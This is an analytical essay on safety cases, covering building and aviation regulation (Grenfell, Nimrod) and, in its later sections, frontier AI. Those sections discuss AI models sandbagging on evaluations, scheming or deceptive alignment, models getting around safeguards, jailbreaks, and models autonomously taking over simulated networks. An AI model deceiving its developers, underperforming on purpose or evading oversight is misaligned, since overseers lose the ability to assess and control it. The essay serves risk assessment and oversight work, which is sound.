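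| Using a numerical confidence method on a real system | 2 |
| Using the results to help decide whether to deploy the system | 6 |

A company that starts writing safety cases only to comply may later find them useful. One practitioner first wrote one because a standard required it, but came to think it was much more important than that. The practitioner's company had produced a safety case for every release of its product, yet when it looked for defeaters, it found about 25 problems it had never noticed, about a dozen of which were hard to fix. This is one person's recollection, but it is good evidence that a company can write safety cases regularly and still miss many problems.

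It is more worrying that only six practitioners mentioned using confidence assessments to help decide whether to deploy a system, because an assessment doesn't protect anyone if the company would release the product regardless of the result. Fourteen used the assessments to communicate with managers and others, which might influence the decision indirectly.

The most common obstacles were extra work, mentioned by 13 practitioners, and poor guidance, mentioned by 12. Numerical methods are especially laborious. One needs four numbers for each claim or piece of evidence at the bottom of the argument and three for each claim above. A real argument can have about 500 of these elements, so an assessor would have to choose 1,500 to 2,000 numbers. Seven practitioners also described problems with safety culture, such as managers reluctant to pay for an assessment that might bring bad news.

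Seventeen of the 19 interviewees said that assessing confidence had helped their projects, though three had also seen it do harm. The sample probably favours assurance cases, because the researchers recruited from their own professional networks and people who see little value in assurance cases are unlikely to spend 16 years working on them. In a 2012 survey of 52 practitioners, few used structured notations such as GSN, whereas 17 of the 19 interviewees had used them by 2024. The notations may have spread, or the difference may reflect how the interviewees were recruited.

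Diemert, who co-wrote the study, has since designed a method to address the practitioners' complaints. The method, described in *Confidence in Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Diemert, 2026), lets assessors express their confidence in phrases such as "very high belief" and combines them using a small programming language. He tested it with several analyses and a case study. A trial with practitioners who had no part in designing it would better test whether it is easier to use.

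### Infusion pumps and high-rise flats

In 2010, after tens of thousands of reports of problems with infusion pumps, the US Food and Drug Administration began asking manufacturers for an assurance case when they applied to sell a new pump. The applications are largely confidential, so outsiders can't easily tell how often the agency rejects an argument or what manufacturers change in response. A fall in overdoses would not by itself show that assurance cases had helped, because the agency also asked for more testing with the people who use the pumps.

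England's safety-case regime for high-rise housing has better public records. Parliament created it through the Building Safety Act 2022, after the Grenfell Tower fire killed 72 people. It covers residential buildings at least 18 metres or seven storeys high. Whoever is responsible for an occupied building must assess the risks of structural failure and spreading fire, take all reasonable steps to control them, and explain both the assessment and the steps in a safety case report. The regulator calls in buildings in batches and decides whether to give each one a *building assessment certificate*.

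The Building Safety Regulator told Parliament that it had refused 268 of the first 346 applications by 29 August 2025. Brocade (2026), a company that publishes guidance for building owners, reports later totals from a freedom of information request. Subtracting the regulator's figures from these totals gives the middle row of the table.

| Period | Approved | Refused | Share refused |
|---|---|---|---|
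| To 29 August 2025 | 78 | 268 | 77% |
| 30 August 2025 to 19 May 2026 | 276 | 390 | 59% |
| Total | 354 | 658 | 65% |

Applications may have improved, but the trend is uncertain. In July 2026 the regulator put the refusal rate for the year so far at 66%, according to Inside Housing's *BSR changing approach to building assessment certificates after two-thirds refused*. The first batch also included the tallest buildings and some with dangerous cladding, so the early refusal rate may not apply to the rest.

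These figures show the regulator is willing to say no, unlike the bodies that are supposed to enforce safety cases for English health software. But a refusal doesn't always mean the safety case was bad, because the certificate also covers other duties. Philip White, then chief inspector of buildings, told the House of Lords Industry and Regulators Committee (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2025) that some owners failed because they had no real plan for involving residents.

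Other owners had not properly assessed the risks, and a few had not considered structural failure at all. By 2026 the regulator's main complaint was that applications often described procedures without showing that the owner was managing safety effectively. The regulator can't say how often this happens, because it does not record reasons for refusal in a form that can be counted. Each owner receives an explanation, but the thousands still waiting can't see which mistakes are most common.

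In Brocade's breakdown by type of owner, resident management companies, which are run by residents who are often volunteers, received certificates in only 18 of 96 decisions (19%). Local councils have professional staff but did about as badly, with 36 approvals out of 182 (20%), so a lack of professional staff may not explain the resident companies' low rate. One group of social housing providers got 47 out of 94 (50%). Differences between the buildings may explain some of this variation, and the figures don't separate the owner's skill from the state of the building.

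Assessments have also been slow, taking twice as long as the regulator expected. It had planned to assess every existing building within five years. It made about 77 decisions a month between August 2025 and May 2026, and at that pace it would need almost 14 years to assess the remaining 12,700 or so buildings. In July 2026 it stopped calling in new applications except where necessary, and promised simpler criteria, clearer guidance and more help for volunteers.

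More owners will probably pass under the new system. They may be managing their buildings better, they may understand the questions better, or the regulator may have become easier to satisfy. To help tell which, inspectors could visit a random sample of approved buildings and check whether the fire doors, alarms and structural repairs match the safety case.

The regulator already has some evidence of this kind. It says the process uncovered serious deficiencies in a number of buildings, and that several agencies had to step in to control the risks. Although it has not published a total, cases where a building was made safer are better evidence than refusal letters.

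### How the Nimrod safety case failed

On 2 September 2006, an RAF Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people on board died. Leaking fuel had touched a pipe at about 400 degrees, in a part of the aircraft that had no automatic fire suppression and that the crew couldn't reach.

The aircraft had a safety case, which should have dealt with exactly this danger. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister who later became a judge, led the inquiry and published *The Nimrod Review* in 2009. The safety case went wrong in several stages:

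1. The Ministry of Defence paid the manufacturer, BAE Systems, to write it. Crews and engineers at the Nimrods' home base took no part, and very few knew that it existed, as Haddon-Cave recalled in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), a speech to nuclear engineers.
2. Many of the people involved assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years. They therefore treated the work as a paperwork exercise, according to an account of the review by Bruxelles2 (2009).
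3. BAE Systems drew up a list of hazards but left 40% of them "open" and 30% "unclassified". The review's summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, puts the fatal fire hazard, number H73, in both groups.
4. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the misleading impression that it had finished the job properly.
5. The ministry's Nimrod team and its independent adviser, the company QinetiQ, accepted the work with little challenge. They signed it off during a PowerPoint presentation.

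The people looking for hazards had found and listed H73, but nobody assessed it properly, and nobody with the power to withhold approval insisted on a proper assessment. Asking how many hazards were still open and checking the answer against the list could have exposed the problem.

The people at the base might also have helped. Nimrods had leaked fuel in the 1970s and 1980s, and the leaks had come to seem normal. Haddon-Cave argues that those who fly and maintain an aircraft know most about how it is really used. Familiarity could have led them to dismiss the risk, but they would at least have known that leaks had happened.

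Conditions in the ministry made a careless review more likely. The ministry was reorganising and trying to save money, and safety became a lower priority, according to the chapter of the Nimrod Review reproduced as UKMAMSOBA's *XV230 Chapter 13*. Its safety-case regime also dated only from 2002, according to Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'*, so the staff who signed off the Nimrod document had at most a few years' experience of it.

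### Paper safety

Haddon-Cave calls the general problem "paper safety", where an organisation puts its effort into safety documents rather than into making the equipment safe. This can be worse than having no document, because people who believe someone has already checked for danger may stop looking for it.

He found several problems in military safety cases besides the Nimrod's. Outside consultants, some of whom had never seen the equipment, wrote long documents partly to justify their fees. They gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. Safety cases for old aircraft described the original design and ignored decades of wear. Auditors checked whether people had followed the right process, so a bad safety case could easily pass.

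Britain's railways had similar problems, including independent checks that looked at the wrong thing. After the Ladbroke Grove train crash of 1999, a senior railway inspector told Lord Cullen that using consultants to write safety cases was "completely ineffective". Another witness complained that auditors followed paper trails without checking what was happening in practice.

GSN can contribute to the illusion. Haddon-Cave had seen diagrams yards long, and warned that complexity can give false comfort. Tim Kelly, who helped to develop GSN, made a similar point in a list of seven traps for safety-case writers. He thought the biggest was to treat the document as the goal. Another was an imbalance of skills, when an organisation has people who can build an argument but nobody who can challenge one.

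Haddon-Cave still thinks safety cases are invaluable. He recommended that the ministry keep them but make them much shorter and write them in-house, with a major role for front-line staff. He also wanted to call them "risk cases", to remind everyone that the equipment might be dangerous. The government accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations, though not the new name, according to slides by the Military Aviation Authority (2014), which was set up in April 2010 as part of the response.

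Writing the safety case in-house should help with missing knowledge, but it doesn't remove the temptation to reach a convenient conclusion. An air force that needs its aircraft has as much reason as the manufacturer to conclude that they are safe. The high-rise regulator's complaint about applications that describe procedures also concerns paper safety, even though many of those applicants were writing about their own homes.

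### Does arguing for safety hide danger?

MIT researcher Nancy Leveson has a more basic objection to safety cases. People asked to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and explain away evidence that it isn't. This is called *confirmation bias*, and it affects honest, competent people too. Leveson would rather have engineers start from the possibility that the system is dangerous and work out how it could cause harm.

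An engineer who has to support the claim that an infusion pump "cuts the flow within one second" will probably test the cut-off and record the results. If asked instead how the pump could kill somebody, the same engineer might think of a nurse silencing an alarm, which has nothing to do with the cut-off.

Haddon-Cave reached a similar view from the military evidence. He describes many safety cases as self-fulfilling prophecies because their writers set out to show that the equipment was safe instead of asking why it might not be. He also endorsed advice from Kelly and his York colleague John McDermid that a safety case should claim "the risks are controlled" and say where more work is needed. This wording is more honest, though a writer could become just as attached to it.

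Supporters of safety cases reply that independent challenge can correct the bias. They argue that whoever writes a safety case will always be partial, like a barrister, so the system needs a capable opponent. Wilkinson takes a similar view of offshore regulation. For this to work, the challenge must also begin early in the design. A reviewer who finds a hot pipe next to a fuel line on a drawing can ask the designers to move it. If the problem were found forty years later, the reviewer would have to ask an air force to ground or rebuild its fleet, and everyone involved would have a strong reason to find the risk acceptable.

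The Nimrod case doesn't refute this reply, because nobody seriously challenged the aircraft's safety case, which was written decades after the aircraft was designed. But the ministry did have an independent adviser, and hiring a separate company isn't enough if its staff don't open the hazard list or are reluctant to delay their client.

The practitioner interviews give some support to deliberate challenge. The company that found 25 new problems did so by looking for reasons to doubt its own argument. But practitioners had no clear rule for when to stop looking, and some hesitated to leave resolved defeaters in the finished safety case, in case outsiders took them as signs of weakness. Removing them would make it harder for the next reviewer to see what the document's writers had worried about.

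The interviews can't show whether challenge removes the bias or only reduces it. Researchers could give several teams the same design with some hidden faults. Half would write a safety case and have it challenged, while the other half would spend the same time looking for ways the design could hurt someone. If the second group found many more faults, Leveson would be right to want a different starting point.

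### Signs that adoption is working

The most direct sign is that designs change. English planners have consulted the Health and Safety Executive about fire safety in tall residential buildings since August 2021. The executive objected to 57% of applications in 2022, 35% in 2023 and 17% in 2024. This check is separate from the safety case for an occupied building, but a similar record for safety cases would be useful. The Building Safety Regulator says that developers began to think about fire earlier. Developers also learned from new guidance that they should expect to provide at least two staircases. Most early objections had concerned buildings with one, so this fairly prescriptive rule may explain much of the fall.

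Reviewers should also reject some claims. A refusal rate of zero in a new regime would be suspicious, since some applicants are bound to make mistakes. A rate of two-thirds could mean that buildings are dangerous or that applicants don't understand the requirements. There should be a record of what each refused owner repaired before reapplying, to help show which explanation is right.

Reviewers need the power to refuse, and enough staff to use it without causing harm. The regulator must also approve building work on high-rise blocks before it starts, in a process separate from the safety case. Between October 2023 and March 2025, those approvals took nine months on average, against a planned 12 weeks, according to CMS (2026). By early October 2025, 869 existing buildings were waiting for approval, 271 of them for cladding work, as Apps reported in *Why are hundreds of existing buildings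 stuck waiting for approval* (2025). People were therefore living with known dangers that owners were waiting for permission to remove.

A House of Lords committee called the delays "unacceptable" but supported the extra scrutiny, according to the Fire Industry Association's *Building Safety Regulator Delays “unacceptable” Asserts House of Lords Committee* (2025). By February 2026 the wait for new schemes had fallen to about 13 weeks. Such delays pressure a regulator to approve doubtful applications, particularly when the government wants 1.5 million new homes.

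A safety case that people use should change after an incident. An outsider could pick ten recent fuel leaks, alarm failures or small fires and check whether the relevant safety case and the equipment changed within a few months. It would be a bad sign if the only change was a new paragraph explaining why the incident didn't matter. The Nimrod's history of fuel leaks, for example, should have prompted someone to ask what the fuel could reach.

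## From engineered systems to general-purpose AI

Many researchers and several companies want to use safety cases for *frontier AI*, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, although the setting has almost nothing in common with an oil platform. An engineer could have found the Nimrod's hot pipe on a drawing, but nobody has a comparable drawing of a large language model, because its developers train it on a vast amount of text and find out afterwards what it can do.

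### The inference behind the proposal

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems*, made a detailed proposal in March 2024. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, followed in October. Both point out that other industries already use safety cases. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan reconstruct the reasoning like this:

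1. Safety-critical industries have used safety cases.
2. Those industries offer techniques that people can translate to frontier AI.
3. Developers should therefore use safety cases for frontier AI.

They add that if nobody applies the techniques to AI, the second step is irrelevant, and experience with reactors and aircraft gives no reason to trust an AI safety case.

The condition is sensible, but meeting it would not be enough. The first step is only that industries used safety cases, not that they benefited from them. Clymer and colleagues cite a review by Sujan and colleagues, but it does not settle whether industries benefited. The hospital teams carried techniques over but often could not fix the hazards they found.

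The proposal also has support that doesn't depend on the analogy. According to Buhl and colleagues, safety cases are a better basis for regulation than specific rules when experts can't say which precautions will work, when rules are slow to change, or when companies know far more than the regulator. It also helps if there are few enough companies for a regulator to review each case properly. They think most of these conditions probably hold for frontier AI, but acknowledge drawbacks such as less consistent enforcement and documents that outsiders may never see. The conditions are good reasons to ask companies for a safety case, but they don't show that anyone can write a good one for frontier AI.

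### What AI safety cases leave out

Feakins and colleagues think that much of the work on AI uses the name and basic idea of a safety case without the practices behind it. They mainly object that this work focuses on the decision to release a finished model. An aircraft is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and test flights confirm only part of that. For a language model, the early decisions might include removing dangerous material from the training data or avoiding models whose reasoning is hard to follow. A company that starts its safety case just before release has already made these decisions.

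Buhl and colleagues mention safety cases that developers begin before building a system and update throughout its life, so nobody seems to reject this approach in principle. But most of the detailed examples are about releasing a system.

Hazard analysis is also thin. Clymer and colleagues consider only catastrophes, such as those causing billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a slightly wrong goal learned by a model would count as a hazard only when the likely damage reaches billions, or only if the model is also *scheming*, meaning that it secretly works against its developers. A safety engineer would normally list the hazard first and then estimate how much harm it could do. A narrow scope is reasonable for a document about catastrophes, but smaller failures can give early warning of large ones, as offshore oil and gas leaks do.

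Another of their criticisms is less convincing. Clymer and colleagues suggest that outside experts write a *risk case* setting out how the model could cause a catastrophe, and that evaluators weigh it against the developer's safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that British defence authorities have already rejected risk cases, which were in any event meant to replace safety cases. But the risk case Haddon-Cave proposed was mainly the same document with a new name and a more sceptical attitude. Clymer and colleagues propose a second document, written by independent opponents, which directly addresses Leveson's worry about confirmation bias.

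### A worked case from the safety engineers

Feakins and colleagues also use GSN to sketch the kind of safety case they would prefer. Its top goal is that the AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. Below that are two hazardous events. The first is that the model has abilities that could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The second is *deceptive alignment*, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims. For each event, the argument covers controls during development, at release and afterwards.

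They also describe in words how a developer might reduce the risk from weapons. The training dataset is too large for the developer to remove all the dangerous information in it, so the developer uses human feedback to train the model to refuse dangerous requests. This works imperfectly, so the developer adds *deliberative alignment*, which teaches the model to reason about safety rules before it answers. Someone with authority then has to accept the remaining risk, including the risk that human feedback can make models tell users what they want to hear.

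This covers much more of a model's life than a set of tests before release. But the evidence in the sketch comes from a dozen publications about different models and methods, so it can't support a claim about any actual system. Like other illustrative examples, the sketch has no external validity, though it shows that GSN can express an argument about frontier AI. A company would have to use it on a real model to find out whether it reveals problems that other methods miss.

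The suggestion that ALARP can deal with extreme harms is harder to accept. Because risk combines probability and severity, even a tiny probability of human extinction is an infinite risk if extinction counts as infinitely bad. Feakins and colleagues say ALARP eases this problem because a developer can stop when the cost of reducing the risk further would be grossly disproportionate. But no finite cost is disproportionate to an infinite harm, so the developer could never stop. ALARP works only if someone puts a finite value on the catastrophe. Frontier AI also has little recognised good practice for inspectors to go by.

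### Abilities that appear after training

Following established practice more closely would not solve everything. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that traditional safety cases depend on predictability. Engineers build a system to a specification, the same input produces the same output, and the argument mostly stays valid until the next design change. A language model learns from a simple objective, such as predicting the next word, and its abilities emerge from the data and the scale of training. These abilities can also change with a different prompt or further training.

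Testing can't easily make up for the missing specification. Suppose a developer tries 10,000 requests and sees no dangerous answers. The developer can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3 in 10,000. If the model answers ten million requests a day, up to about 3,000 of those answers could still be dangerous.

Even this calculation is valid only if the tests resemble real use, and some users will deliberately look for requests that the testers missed, which is not a problem when testing a pump for mechanical faults.

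Clymer and colleagues therefore describe four kinds of argument that a developer could make:

| Argument | What the developer claims | A main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | The model could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting | Testers may not think of every way to misuse it |
| Control | The model could not cause one with the existing safeguards in place | Users or the model may get around the safeguards |
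| Trustworthiness | The model could cause one but will reliably behave well | Tests may miss rare failures or differ from real use |
| Deference | Credible AI advisers judge that the model is safe | Someone must first show that the advisers are trustworthy |

They expect developers to move down this list as models improve. They also rated sixteen more specific arguments on practicality, how much confidence each could provide and whether it would work for very powerful models. No argument got full marks on all three.

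### The cyber inability argument

Inability is the simplest claim to defend, and companies were already relying on it when Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, turned it into an explicit argument about hacking. Four of the seven people who wrote the template worked at the British government institute that tests frontier models, now called the AI Security Institute (AISI). The template uses CAE and would form one branch of a complete safety case. It has these steps:

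1. *Claim*: the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk if the company releases it. The claim contains no number, because Goemans and colleagues think that nobody can yet measure such risks reliably.
2. *Types of attack*: the developer divides attacks into conventional ones, which resemble past attacks, and novel ones.
3. *Risk models*: for conventional attacks, the developer describes specific dangers, each with an attacker, a method and a target. In the main example, a technically minded person with no hacking expertise uses the model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure.
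4. *Proxy tasks*: nobody can test this on a real power station, so the developer chooses safe tasks that need similar skills. The template uses *capture-the-flag* challenges, in which the hacker has to find a string of characters hidden in a computer system.
5. *Threshold*: the model must not raise the non-expert to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice", the next type of attacker up.
6. *Test*: the developer runs the tasks and argues that the results reflect the model's full ability.

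Suppose non-experts with a search engine solve 20% of the tasks and apprentices solve 50%. If non-experts solve 35% with the model's help, the model has made them better, but not as good as apprentices, so the claim holds. If they solve 60% with the next model's help, the claim fails.

The argument assumes that anyone who could carry out the real attack should also be able to do the proxy tasks, so a model that fails the tasks probably can't help much with the attack. Passing them doesn't prove that the model is dangerous, because the real attack may be much harder.

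The last step can go wrong if testers don't try hard enough. A model may do better with tools, more attempts or extra training on similar tasks. It might also deliberately underperform, which researchers call *sandbagging*. Extra training on examples of the task can help reveal hidden ability, but a hostile government may have better examples than the testers. Commercial pressure could also lead a company to choose tasks its model does badly on.

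Goemans and colleagues deliberately chose the "easiest" risk models, reasoning that an AI model that can't help with basic attacks probably can't help with sophisticated ones. This is sensible when the concern is the skill an attack requires, but less so when it is the number of attacks. An expert who already knows how to break into a network might use a mediocre AI model to attack a hundred networks at once. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge this gap and suggest further work on AI systems that attack without a human hacker, which they described in 2024 as speculative.

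### The test result fails first

As models improve, the first premise to fail is that they score low on the tests, even if the risk models and proxy tasks are as good as ever. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025) gives AISI's figures for 2023 and 2025. More recent results come from AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), UC Today, Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) and Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

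| Period | Model | Result in AISI's tests |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Leading models | Under 9% success on apprentice-level tasks |
| 2025 | Leading models | About 50% on apprentice-level tasks; first success on an expert-level task |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Over 85% on apprentice-level tasks and 73% on expert-level tasks; took over a simulated company network in 3 of 10 attempts |
| May 2026 | A later version of the same model | Took over the same network in 6 of 10 attempts |
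| December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | Took over a much better defended simulated network in every completed run |

These percentages measure models working alone, while the template requires a comparison of people with and without a model's help. But a model that solves most expert-level tasks by itself can clearly take a non-expert past the apprentice level, so a developer of a leading model could no longer honestly fill in the template as written.

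The developer could replace the tasks with harder ones. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, it grows almost sixfold in a year, so the new tasks may soon become too easy as well. Easy tasks also stop distinguishing between models. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that, in tests of single skills, GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% on simulated network attacks and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, averaged 94%. But GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time on AISI's well-defended network.

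Harder tasks create a subtler problem, because the one-way inference only works if the proxy is no harder than the real attack. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures may not support a new inability argument, because the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026). A model that fails to break into it might still break into a hospital with old computers. So a developer who raises the difficulty to get a reassuring score has to rely more on the claim that the tasks are good proxies, which is much harder to support.

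The latest successes do not prove that the models can defeat any organisation, either. Help Net Security reports that the testers had turned off the models' safeguards and some of the network's protections, and that no human defenders were watching. A mistake in the network's setup also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. An inability argument can therefore fail even though no one has shown how dangerous the model is.

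Low scores have also become harder to trust. AISI found that Mythos Preview kept improving up to the limit of 100 million *tokens*, the chunks of text that a model reads and writes, and expected further gains beyond it. A model that fails within one token limit might succeed with a higher one, so its score is only a lower bound on its ability.

Companies have started to rely on other arguments, as Clymer and colleagues predicted. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached "Critical", a threshold in its safety policy that covers attacks on hardened targets without human help. In its safety document for the model, OpenAI emphasises monitoring and greater resistance to *jailbreaks* (tricks for getting around a model's refusals). These are claims about safeguards, so evidence that the model is bad at hacking would not support them.

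Developers of *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run, have fewer safety arguments available because users can remove the safeguards. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* (2026) reports AISI's estimate that these models are four to seven months behind the leading closed ones. If that gap holds, open-weight models could match GPT-6.2 Astra by about the middle of 2027. Their developers could then no longer make an inability argument, and they can't recall a model that people have already copied.

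### Attacks that nobody has imagined

The template handles novel attacks differently because nobody can design a test for an attack they haven't thought of. Goemans and colleagues rely instead on evidence that the developer monitors for new kinds of attack, has a procedure for revising the safety case, and can take the model offline in an emergency.

Feakins and colleagues give this branch as an example of evidence attached to a claim without an argument. Their own sketch also joins sub-goals directly to evidence, as GSN allows. But the missing argument matters more here, because a monitoring plan and an off switch don't show that the company will notice an attack and stop it before it does serious harm. To show that, the company has to argue that it can respond quickly enough. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run against the well-defended network took 15.4 hours, so the company might have less than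 a day to respond to a similar attack.

Goemans and colleagues list slow detection and a company's reluctance to withdraw a profitable product as defeaters, and leave both for whoever writes the full safety case to address. In 2024 they could reasonably treat novel attacks as a remote possibility, since earlier models had not led to any. In the December 2026 tests, the models devised new techniques, ran experiments and built their own tools, behaviour AISI had not seen in its earlier simulated networks.

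### Templates for a government tender system

The cyber template covers one kind of danger and one kind of argument. Lee and colleagues, most of whom work at Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, wanted something that people could reuse for many AI systems. They classify claims into three types, arguments into five and evidence into seven, and provide templates for combining them. They also offer patterns for four common problems:

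- developers discover a system's abilities only by testing it
- there is no agreed right answer to check the system against
- the system keeps changing after approval
- someone has to decide whether a measured risk is below an acceptable threshold

The case study is a real AI system that evaluates tenders, the bids that companies submit for government contracts. It contrasts usefully with the work on catastrophes, because most organisations that need an AI safety case will be buying an ordinary product that contains someone else's model. It also illustrates the problem of having no clear right answer, since experienced officials can disagree about which bid is best.

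One solution is to argue that the AI is no worse than the process it replaces. Suppose two panels of officials choose the same winner in 85% of tenders, and the AI agrees with each panel 85% of the time. By this measure, the AI seems about as consistent with a panel as another panel is. But if officials have always favoured large, familiar companies, an AI that learned from their decisions could do the same, and the comparison would make it look safe. Lee and colleagues recognise the underlying weakness that many of the human processes used as baselines have never been formally certified.

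The people who designed the templates also present the case study, so it can show that the approach is feasible, but not that a procurement officer could apply it using only the published paper. A better test would be to give the same tender system to two departments that had no part in the work, and compare the hazards they listed and the changes they made. A department that used an ordinary risk assessment would be a useful comparison.

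### A hazard-analysis method from Leveson

Thin hazard analysis may be easier to fix by borrowing methods from other industries. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) points out that AI companies' published policies mention expert workshops and internal discussions but no systematic method for finding hazards. He tried one such method, Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which engineers use in aviation, cars and railways. Leveson, the critic of safety cases, wrote the STPA handbook with John Thomas.

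STPA looks for harm that comes from the way parts of a system interact, even if every part works. The analyst goes through four stages:

1. List the losses that people want to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them.
2. Draw the people, teams and software that control something, along with the commands they give and the feedback they receive.
3. Work out how each command could be unsafe.
4. Describe the circumstances that could cause this.

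One command is an order to shut down an AI model, which is also the last resort in the cyber template. STPA prompts the analyst to consider four ways that it could go wrong:

| Prompt | Possible failure |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives the command | The company leaves the model running during an attack |
| Someone gives it when they shouldn't | The company shuts the model down over a false alarm |
| It comes at the wrong time | The company acts after the damage is done |
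| It lasts for the wrong length of time | The company keeps the model offline long after fixing the problem |

In the fourth stage, the analyst asks why the company might act too late. For example, the person with authority might be asleep, or the alert might go to a team that can't shut anything down. The answers would help test the claim that the company can respond to a novel attack in time.

Mylius concludes that STPA can find causes that unstructured methods may miss. That is plausible, but he did not compare STPA with an ordinary expert workshop on the same system. He also analysed a scenario from a published paper rather than a system that a company was running. The most practical evidence he cites is from Google, where two engineers worked part-time on an STPA pilot for five months. They found defects, and fixing these earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.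 But the pilot covered ordinary software, and the estimate depends on hindsight.

STPA analyses the whole organisation and its software, so it can't reveal what a model is able to do. It might show that a company would react too slowly to a dangerous new ability, but testers would still have to discover the ability. Mylius suggests that language models could do more of the analysis, which would save experts time but might mean they learn less from the analysis.

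### Will companies write serious safety cases?

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, doubts that companies will produce *high-assurance* safety cases if extremely capable AI arrives within a few years. Such cases would give very strong grounds for believing that catastrophe is unlikely. Mylius summarises the two main obstacles as security and scheming. A company would have to stop anyone from stealing the model, because a thief could run it without safeguards. It would also have to deal with the possibility that the model behaves well only because it is waiting for an opportunity to misbehave.

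This is so hard because of the confidence required. Suppose that after all its tests, a company still thinks there is a 5% chance that its model is scheming. If the regulator accepts at most a 0.1% chance of catastrophe, the company has to show that it would stop a scheming model at least 98% of the time. It would have to show this after seeing few scheming models, if any.

In *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, Greenblatt (2025) proposes that companies publish risk reports instead of safety cases. A risk report would gather the evidence for and against danger, including past incidents, broken commitments and employees' views. Ideally, independent outsiders with full access would write it. He thinks that asking researchers to argue for safety would distort their thinking, especially if the company would release the model regardless of what they found.

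He also considers the objection that his own proposal would make it easier for a company to carry on, because critics would have to prove danger while the company controls most of the evidence. If the company had to prove safety and couldn't, the natural conclusion would be that it should stop. Greenblatt agrees that the burden of proof should be on the company, but he doesn't expect a poor or missing safety case to trigger strong action, and he thinks an emphasis on safety cases will mostly produce bad ones.

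Feakins and colleagues reply that he is describing what safety engineers call paper safety. In their view, a proper safety case collects evidence about risk throughout development, so it already does much of what he wants. This is a fair answer to the complaint about one-sided documents, but not to his prediction about incentives. A company in a hurry can write a bad safety case even if it knows what a good one looks like, and the Nimrod safety case went wrong in a country with decades of experience.

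Mylius makes a more modest claim in reply, that systematic hazard analysis would improve risk assessments even if companies release models without high-assurance safety cases.

The disagreement is smaller than it first appears. Greenblatt would let companies include a safety case in the risk report for others to criticise, which is close to what Clymer and colleagues recommend, pairing a safety case with a risk case. He also wants companies to say when they can no longer argue convincingly that their systems are safe. A commenter on his post adds that risk reports don't have to coincide with new releases. That could be an advantage, because Mythos Preview's results improved between versions of the same model.

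A risk report still needs a reader who can act on it, and the hospital teams often had none. AI companies have far more money than a hospital ward, but they also have competitors, and after a frank report a board might have to choose between delaying a valuable product and accepting a risk it now knows about.

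## From one AI model, developer or legal system to the next

Frontier AI companies release new models every few months, so they have a strong reason to reuse the safety argument from the last one. The best record of how this works is the series of risk reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began publishing in 2025. They resemble the reports Greenblatt wants, except that the company writes them itself.

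### Successive reports from one company

In the first report, a trial run titled *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed the danger from *misaligned* models, which pursue aims their developers did not intend. They concluded that the risk of such a model's actions contributing substantially to a later catastrophe was very low but not negligible.

Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk report was about Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, but it also claimed to cover future models within a stated scope, according to the *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) by METR, a California nonprofit that tests frontier models. This transfer claim is explicit, and critics can check its limits. Anthropic still wrote a new sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and began a series of broader reports on several kinds of danger.

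Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) and *Risk Report* (August 2026) build their arguments about misalignment from similar parts. The table shows some of the corresponding parts.

| February 2026 | Nearest claim in August 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Experience with earlier models | Experience with earlier models suggests that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely | Kept |
| The incentives that training creates | The training of these particular models is somewhat unlikely to have caused it | Redone for the new models |
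| Researchers find it hard to produce coherently or subtly misaligned models | Experience with deliberately adversarial training suggests that it is somewhat unlikely | Kept in another form |
| Tests find no dangerous, coherent misaligned goals | New tests suggest that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely, and the expected harm from known misalignment is low | Redone and split in two |

The most interesting change is in the last row. In February, Anthropic accepted that its models were misaligned in a limited way in some contexts, but denied that they had dangerous, coherent goals of their own. In August, it claimed that the expected harm from the misalignment it already knew of was low and, separately, that its safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe. This kind of argument can still hold after a model is found to misbehave, but it depends more on the safeguards working.

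The claim in the first row depends on transfer, because it treats the good behaviour of old models as evidence about new ones. The August report lists two ways this could go wrong. Abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models get bigger, and models might recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

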